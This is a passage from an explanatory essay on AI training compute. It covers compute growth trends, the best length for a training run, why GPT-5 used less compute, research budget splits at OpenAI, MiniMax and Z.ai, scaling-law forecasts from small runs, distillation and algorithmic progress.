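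Autoresearch's rules create the same bias. Because of the five-minute limit, the agent discards any change that makes each training step more useful but slows the steps down too much. The speedrun track that Prime Intellect used counts steps and has no time limit, so a method that runs slowly on today's chips can still win, though contestants have to wait longer for each result while they develop it.

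## Why the largest training runs still take months

Researchers can now test many ideas in training runs of a few minutes, but OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. With today's hardware, a company could repeat that run much faster. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta has enough chips for 23 runs of that size each month, or about 70 in the time the original took.

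Lee's figure is for the site's total output. A single run spread over the whole site would take longer than a twenty-third of a month, because oversized batches and communication between chips would make it less efficient, but it would probably still finish in days or weeks. Frontier runs still take months because companies have used better hardware mainly to make the runs larger.

### How fast training compute has grown

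Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone machine learning systems from 1952 to 2022, with the compute that went into training each one. They plotted the logarithm of compute against publication date and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the doubling times:

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Range | Growth per year |
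|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17–29 months | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4–9 months | 4.3 times |
| Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 8–17 months | 2.3 times |

Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thompson and colleagues add that computing power per dollar rose at a similar pace, so the cost of training a network stayed roughly stable for decades. Researchers were using better chips to do larger runs, but they weren't spending much more on each run. After 2010, compute grew too fast for better chips alone to explain it.

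The table's last row reflects a break that Sevilla and colleagues see in late 2015. Companies began to publish models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time, starting with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The evidence that these large-scale models form a separate trend is weak. Sevilla and colleagues picked them out by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and they write that they "are not confident in the distinction". They also found that the compute used by record-setting models grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

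Estimates of how fast training compute grew in this period depend heavily on which models researchers include. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of 15 systems by Amodei and Hernandez, which found that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Lyzhov later found that growth had almost stopped, since GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017.

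In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Among the top five models, the total increase is about 10,000-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds a similar rate, 4.1 times a year, for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

### The largest known run

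The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares it with the network that Bell Labs trained to read zip codes, assuming that Grok 4 trained for 100 days, about as long as GPT-4:

| | Zip-code network, 1989 | Grok 4, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^15 times |
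| Run time | 3 days | 100 days (assumed) | 33 times |
| Average speed | 250,000 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^14 times |

Between the 1989 network and Grok 4, the computing speed available for a training run rose about 200 trillion-fold, but the amount of computation in the run rose even more, by a factor of nearly 10^16, so training took longer. At Grok 4's average speed, the arithmetic for the 1989 network would take about a billionth of a second. No machine could finish the original run that fast, because the network adjusted its weights after every image, almost 168,000 times, one after another.

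Estimates for recent models can be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, even the most reliable category of estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the least reliable by a factor of 31. Errors of this size barely affect a comparison with 1989, but they could easily change the order of the top few models.

Companies may also have done larger runs without publishing the details. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP to train Claude Mythos, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Greenblatt based the guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute.

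The hardware for much larger runs exists. Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilization, that is 6 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second. If a single run could use the whole site efficiently, Grok 4's training could be repeated in about ten days, and a run with ten times as much compute would take about 100 days.

### How much comes from better hardware

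The cost of the largest runs has grown 3.5 times a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Because the two factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from their logarithms:

share from better hardware per dollar = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5.2 ≈ 0.40 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 24%

Better hardware per dollar therefore supplies about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending supplies the rest. This split is approximate because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for price-performance growth, 36% to 66% a year, would put the hardware share between 20% and 29%.

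Compute is also the product of the number of chips, their useful speed and the run time, so the growth can be divided that way too. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models have trained for about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Del Sozzo and colleagues' doubling time of 1.43 years for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips works out to 1.62 times a year. If utilization stayed the same, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.2 times a year to make up the rest of the fivefold increase:

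| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.2 times | 49% |
| Faster chips | 1.62 times | 30% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 21% |

Faster chips account for a larger share of the growth here than better hardware per dollar did in the cost calculation, because faster chips also cost more. The two calculations are consistent. Each year, training runs use 2.2 times as many chips for 1.4 times as long, or about 3.1 times as many chip-hours. The release prices of Nvidia's chips rose 15% a year, doubling about every five years. Multiplying 3.1 by 1.15 gives about 3.6, close to the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the figures cover different years and different sets of chips.

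The share of growth that comes from longer runs depends on the starting date. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, compared with 21% in the table, which starts in 2020.

Training runs in image recognition also gained compute mainly by using more chips. Thompson and colleagues report that AlexNet trained on two graphics chips for five to six days in 2012. In 2017, ResNeXt-101 used eight chips for more than ten days, and in 2019, NoisyStudent used about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days. From AlexNet to NoisyStudent, the number of chips rose about 500-fold, while the training time hardly changed. By 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the largest clusters had more than 100,000 chips.

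### Why runs have become longer

For a company that already has a cluster, the quickest way to double a run's compute is to train for twice as long. Doubling the number of chips takes more money up front and often a new building. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million US homes use, takes around two years to build.

Training longer on the same chips avoids wasting compute on oversized batches, because each extra week adds a full week of training. Models that train on more data also need more successive steps, however many chips are available.

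During a long run, a company can't use the chips to serve customers or test new ideas, and it has to wait longer for a model it can sell. The training methods may also be out of date by the time the run ends.

### The longest run worth doing

That last cost suggests a limit on how long a run should be. Suppose a company wants the best possible model on a fixed date, and each run keeps the hardware and methods it started with. An early start gives more training time, but a late start gives better chips and methods. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at time T achieves

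effective compute = L × e^(g × (T − L))

in units that make the constant factor 1. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra compute.

Starting slightly earlier raises the training time by a fraction 1/L for each unit of time added. It also means using older technology, which lowers the effective speed by a fraction g. An earlier start is worthwhile as long as 1/L is greater than g, so the best length is

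L = 1/g

Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35 times a year, slightly less than in its newer estimate. Multiplying the two gains makes a given budget 4.05 times as effective each year. The continuous rate g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.40 per year, so the best length for a training run is 1/g, or about 8.6 months.

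The formula also gives the loss from choosing a different length:

| Run length | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A company that starts an 18-month run would end up behind a competitor that waits almost ten months, buys newer chips at the same price and finishes on the same day. But runs somewhat shorter than the best length, 8.6 months, do almost as well. A six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum with 30% fewer chip-hours, so a company with other uses for its chips has good reason to stop well before 8.6 months.

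Better methods are most of the reason to keep runs short. If only hardware improved, by a factor of 1.35 a year, the best length for a run would be 40 months. The rate of improvement in methods is the most uncertain input, ranging from a factor of two to a factor of six a year. The best length is about 12 months at the slow end and less than six months at the fast end. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

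On current trends, run lengths would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of five. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster or splitting runs across several clusters.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a run can't benefit from anything that appears after it starts. Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly bought chips partway through, so it leaves growing budgets out of its main calculation. If a run were limited to its starting budget, and budgets grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, the best length would fall to about 4.5 months.

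Developers who can also introduce better methods during a run lose less by starting early, so a longer run can make sense. One way is to continue pretraining a finished model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov infers from published training data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both do this. If so, it may no longer be clear when one run ends and the next begins.

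### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of ever-larger training runs. Until then, each whole version number in the series had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's estimates, listed in *Power & grid demand*, put its total training compute at only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the 4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, released that February.

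GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to progress in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training effectively, mainly by rewarding models for reasoning their way to correct answers. With these techniques, a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance.

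In Epoch AI's illustration, pretraining a model once cost $200 million and now costs $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The estimate of a tenfold drop in pretraining cost comes from limited data and varies between tests.

Figures that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026 support this explanation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning afterward. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general index of capability:

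| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, as expected from its large pretraining run, but o3 scored 12 points higher. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with about the same loss.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply its new post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. Post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and suitable problems, which take time to create. OpenAI also faced strong competition from Anthropic in coding.

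Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, based on projections reported by The Information. Final training runs take up only a minority of such budgets.

GPT-5 also shows that the best models aren't always the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase. Anthropic's recent models fit the same pattern. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

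McCandlish's figure includes post-training, as backslashN points out. By that figure, most of the year's Claude models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Nesov notes that "most" may not include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more. The fivefold trend describes the models with the most training compute, so it can continue while many of the best models use much less.

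Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be a temporary exception. It cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it in eight months. After that, a developer can't expand post-training much without making the whole run more expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

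In August 2026, 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* reported a rumor that GPT-6 had about 10 trillion parameters, more than five times a common estimate for GPT-4. But the number of parameters alone doesn't determine training compute, especially if the model uses only some of them for each token.

### A warning about cost

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues warned that progress in deep learning was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They based this warning on a theoretical argument and data from 1,058 research papers.

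Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of training examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to its data, compute grows with the square of the data. Statistical theory implies that, in general, error falls at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error would then take at least four times the data and 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute.

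For image recognition on ImageNet, Thompson and colleagues found that compute grew with about the ninth power of performance, which means that halving the error would take about 500 times as much compute. Their range for the exponent runs from seven to almost fourteen, so halving the error could take anywhere from 128 to about 15,000 times as much. The relationship was real but loose, since differences in compute explained only 43% of the variation in performance.

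They were right that costs would rise steeply. The most expensive example in their paper cost millions of dollars, while Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. That is about a doubling each year, well below the general trend of 3.5 times a year, perhaps because recent large runs are missing from the public data.

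So far, though, the cost hasn't stopped the growth. Thompson and colleagues underestimated how much companies would be willing and able to pay. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, a run as expensive as Grok 4's would use just over 1% of Anthropic's yearly spending. Thompson and colleagues also predicted that rising costs would push researchers toward more efficient methods, such as the new post-training techniques behind GPT-5.

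The cost of the largest training run can't keep growing indefinitely. If it grew 3.5-fold each year from $500 million in 2025, it would reach about $260 billion in 2030, more than six times what Anthropic now spends on all its compute in a year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue until then.

Chip supply sets another limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter multiplies by 2.5 each year. The computing power needed for the largest runs multiplies by about 3.6, even after allowing for longer runs, so these runs take up a growing share of the world's supply. The leading developers still have some room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

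## How companies divide research compute between small and large experiments

Denain and Wu estimated how much of their research and training budgets OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on final training runs:

| Company | Spending period | Research and training compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
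| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments of many sizes, basic research, models they never released, and synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion this way.

### How reliable the shares are

When MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed their compute spending but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the FLOP for each released model, converted them into chip-hours and multiplied by an hourly price. They assumed Nvidia H800 chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, with 15–35% utilization for pretraining. The H800 has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Companies pay for compute before they release a model, so Denain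 and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later.

OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, which made the total $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final runs would fall from 9.6% to 8%.

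The cost of GPT-4.5, the largest of OpenAI's runs in the estimate, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The lowest values for chips, days and price give a cost of $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of $5 billion.

The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final training runs depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. If it cost $51 million and the other models cost what Denain and Wu estimate, final runs took nearly half of the money. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

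The total for MiniMax is uncertain too. Another table from Epoch AI lists $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the table is right, the company spent more over the full year than they estimate, and its final runs took a smaller share. The evidence is good enough to say that final runs took less than half of the spending at all three companies, but not to rank them by that share.

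These figures are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Experiments usually have lower utilization than final runs, so each dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP. If final runs reached 30% utilization and everything else reached 15%, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would account for 17.5% of its FLOP.

### What Anthropic's filing adds

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives a much larger total but doesn't show how the company divides it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing was the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion. The investment research firm Sacra puts the first nine months of the year at $18.8 billion, including infrastructure. Both figures cover both research and serving users.

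OpenAI has no comparable prospectus. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

Press reports allow rough estimates of how AI companies divided their compute in 2025. Epoch AI's table puts Anthropic's compute at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between these two uses that year, after giving research and training a larger share in 2024.

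Anthropic has published figures for one week in July 2026, when safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and research carried out by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). These figures group compute by the purpose of the work and who did it, so they can't be compared with the share for final runs.

### How small runs stand in for a large one

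Companies can't afford to test many ideas at full size. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million to train, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, so the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything else in 2024 would have paid for only 11 more runs like it. If one idea in 35 works, as in Karpathy's search with an agent, OpenAI would probably not have found a working idea in 11 tests.

Small runs are useful because error often falls predictably as training grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed this for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks on increasingly large portions of a dataset, such as 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, and searched for the best network at each size. The project used about 50 years of GPU time.

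In each field, error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. The exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, closer to zero than the −0.5 or −1 that most theories predicted. For translation the exponent was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data.

Hestness and colleagues measured error against data. Developers of language models usually plot loss against compute, with this formula:

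loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the compute used in the run, c is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, a sets the curve's height above that floor, and b sets how quickly the loss falls as C grows.

An invented example shows how a company can use the curve. It wants to predict the loss of a run of 10^25 FLOP and starts with four small ones:

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the previous run |
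|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.400 | – |
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 0.400 |
| 10^20 | 2.700 | 0.300 |
| 10^21 | 2.475 | 0.225 |

Each drop is 75% of the one before. If that continues, the remaining drops will total 0.675, which puts the floor c at 1.8. The exponent b is about 0.125, because 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75. Subtracting the next four drops from the last loss gives a predicted loss of 2.014 at 10^25 FLOP.

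The four small runs together use about 0.01% of the large run's compute. In practice, the company needs several runs at each size to find good settings, but even 20 at each size would use only 0.2%.

A small measurement error can spoil the forecast. If the last run scores 2.465 instead of 2.475, a curve through the last three points predicts 1.935 for the large run. The 0.01 error in the measurement becomes an error of almost 0.08 in the forecast, more than the company would gain by raising compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

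The company can catch this with one intermediate run. At 10^23 FLOP, the correct curve predicts 2.180 and the faulty one 2.137, a difference large enough to notice. The intermediate run uses 1% of the final run's compute. It can also expose a bug or a bad setting that does no harm in small models.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

The curve is useful only if every model on it has good settings, and the best settings change with model size. The learning rate causes the most trouble. A unit in a wide layer adds up more inputs than one in a narrow layer, so the same small change to every weight can shift its output much more. A learning rate that suits a small network can therefore make a large one unstable.

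One solution is to scale a network's settings with its width so that the best base learning rate, before scaling, stays about the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues developed this method, called μP, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). With the common optimizer Adam, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the same factor that the width grows. If 0.01 works best in a network 256 units wide, the inner layers of a network 4,096 units wide get 0.01 ÷ 16, or 0.000625. The method also adjusts the starting weights and the scale of the output layer.

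Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much compute as the large run. But the theory behind this transfer mainly covers changes in width. A bigger model usually also has more layers and trains on more data, and the best learning rate can shift with both.

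Another solution is to measure the best learning rate at many small sizes and fit a formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, did this with about 3,700 language models and nearly a million chip-hours. According to its formula, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data should be trained with about 0.4 times the learning rate. A company that uses the formula can skip most of these measurements, though it may need to check the result if its optimizer or type of network differs from the paper's.

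### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was accurate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the small runs used no more than about 2 × 10^21 FLOP each. Eight H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week.

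OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, because a company can't tell from a low loss which tasks a model can do. This time it used models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it left out problems that some of the small models never solved. The forecast was again close for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

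*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar method, which Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The small runs ranged from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and the final run used 3.8 × 10^25. Meta first predicted the final model's loss on the correct answers to school science questions. It then used the relation between loss and accuracy in earlier models to predict the final model's score, and the prediction was only slightly too low. The small runs also helped Meta choose the model's size, because they suggested that about 402 billion parameters would be best for that amount of compute.

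Both are successes that the developers chose to publish, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. They also predict the result of a fixed method. Choosing between two methods is harder, because the forecasts for both can be nearly right and still rank them in the wrong order.

### Ideas that change places

If every method had the same scaling exponent, a small test would be enough to choose between them. Hestness and colleagues found roughly this pattern, in which better networks lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger runs, including the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

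A small difference in steepness can reverse a result. The table compares the method from the earlier example with an invented alternative that has the same floor but keeps 78% of the remaining loss at each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 75%:

| Compute (FLOP) | Original method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.000 | 2.900 |
| 10^21 | 2.475 | 2.469 |
| 10^25 | 2.014 | 2.048 |

At 10^19 FLOP the alternative method looks clearly better than the original, and at 10^21 the two are almost tied. At 10^25 the alternative is worse, and the original could reach the same loss with less than a third of the compute. A researcher who tested only at the smallest scale would pick the wrong method for the largest run. Testing at two or three scales shows whether the advantage is shrinking, which is a better guide than how large it is in any single test.

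Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dropping an idea that makes a small model worse but would have helped a large one. This is easier to miss because they usually don't test an idea on a large model after it fails on a small one.

### Abilities that small models lack

Some experiments give no useful result at small scale. Hestness and colleagues found that networks trained on very little data do little better than guessing, and that error starts to fall as a power law only with more data. An experiment comparing two sets of math problems as training data may show no difference if the model is too small to solve any of the problems, even if one set would teach a larger model much more.

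The way a task is scored can exaggerate the problem. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish correctly less than once in a thousand tries. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time. The ability seems to appear suddenly although each step has improved gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers can often avoid this distortion by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, as Meta did.

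Extrapolating from smaller models doesn't help when a trend changes direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well, which a curve fitted to the earlier models' results would not have predicted.

### Why reinforcement learning needs larger tests

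Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 97% for a stronger model that succeeds 20% of the time. Researchers therefore need a fairly capable model even for an experiment, or they have to use easier problems, on which the experiment may give different results.

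The experiments also use chips inefficiently because the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for this stage than for pretraining. Their main text gives a range of 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%. At 5% utilization, each useful FLOP takes six times as much chip time as at 30%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues tried to make reinforcement learning runs predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, about eight times as many as the *LinMix* project. They fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, with the success rate rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method moved the ceiling, while others only made the model reach it sooner. Some methods that performed better early on performed worse by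 the end.

Their longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and they predicted its result well from the first half. That is a useful prediction, but it extrapolates to only twice the compute, compared with at least 10,000 times for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. A company that needs half of a long run to predict the rest saves much less compute than one that can rely on a week-long run on eight chips.

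### What a company with less compute can copy

Leading companies spend compute on failed experiments as well as successful ones. A follower that learns which idea worked can skip most of the failures, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Without its video models, MiniMax's share is also close to Z.ai's, so the three companies offer little evidence either way.

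Two other cases are better examples of successful copying. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, used 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and speculates that o1 used ten times as much.

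Followers can also train on a leading model's answers, which is usually called distillation. This can take little text, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to another model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI thinks may have amounted to 100 billion tokens.

How well a distilled model performs depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. A leading company can also keep its best model private, which prevents followers from distilling it.

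Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Copying methods helps smaller companies less than it might seem, because leaders can also copy smaller rivals, especially those that publish. Small companies do make discoveries, and may be more willing to take risks because each failed run costs them less. But tests of whether a discovery holds in a large model are the experiments they can least afford.

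A follower also needs time to train its own model. If it understood a new method on the day of release and then trained for three months, the leader could use that time to improve. In practice, the follower first has to work out which details matter, and it can learn little from a released model about the settings and data used to train it.

A company with a tenth of a leader's compute should therefore probably use small runs to tune methods that others have already shown to work at large scale, rather than to search widely for new ones. It can take the network type and general training method from published work, and train a series of small models to set the learning rate and choose the data mix. It should keep enough compute for an intermediate check and for its own reinforcement learning, since a model usually needs practice of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

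## How much algorithmic progress depends on more compute

Better methods have steadily cut the compute needed for a given result, but growing compute may itself explain much of this progress. Brundage suggested that this is partly because researchers with faster hardware can search for better algorithms more quickly. They might never have found some methods without large experiments. Some methods also save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so they become more valuable as companies can afford larger runs.

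If compute had stopped growing in 2012, researchers might still have invented many of today's methods but gained much less from them. Separate studies have examined how much compute it took to find new methods and how much compute those methods save.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually fix a result, such as a certain loss, and compare how much compute an old and a new method need to reach it. If the old method needs 10^20 FLOP and the new one 10^19, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. When progress is steady, they can also give the time in which the required compute halves:

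yearly gain = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 16 months means methods become 1.7 times as efficient each year, and a halving time of eight months means 2.8 times.

Dorner applied the same approach to the number of video frames a program needs to learn Atari games. The number needed to match earlier programs such as DQN halved about every 10 to 18 months.

Treating such gains as extra effective compute is valid only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

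### Estimates from chess to image recognition

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined fields including chess, Go, physics simulation and factoring large numbers. In many of them, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that.

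Grace warned that such figures are probably optimistic, because people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast. Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once improved by only 5–15% a year in regular contests. Surveys that picked their test problems afterward showed much faster progress.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained a series of image networks until each was as accurate as AlexNet. The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. EfficientNet, the most efficient network, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass.

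The exact figure depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly than usual, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The figure also varies with the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on ImageNet and less than one month for 88%.

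EfficientNet matched AlexNet with a small fraction of AlexNet's compute, so the 44-fold gain didn't require larger training runs. But finding EfficientNet took extra compute, because its developers used an automated search that tries many designs.

### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

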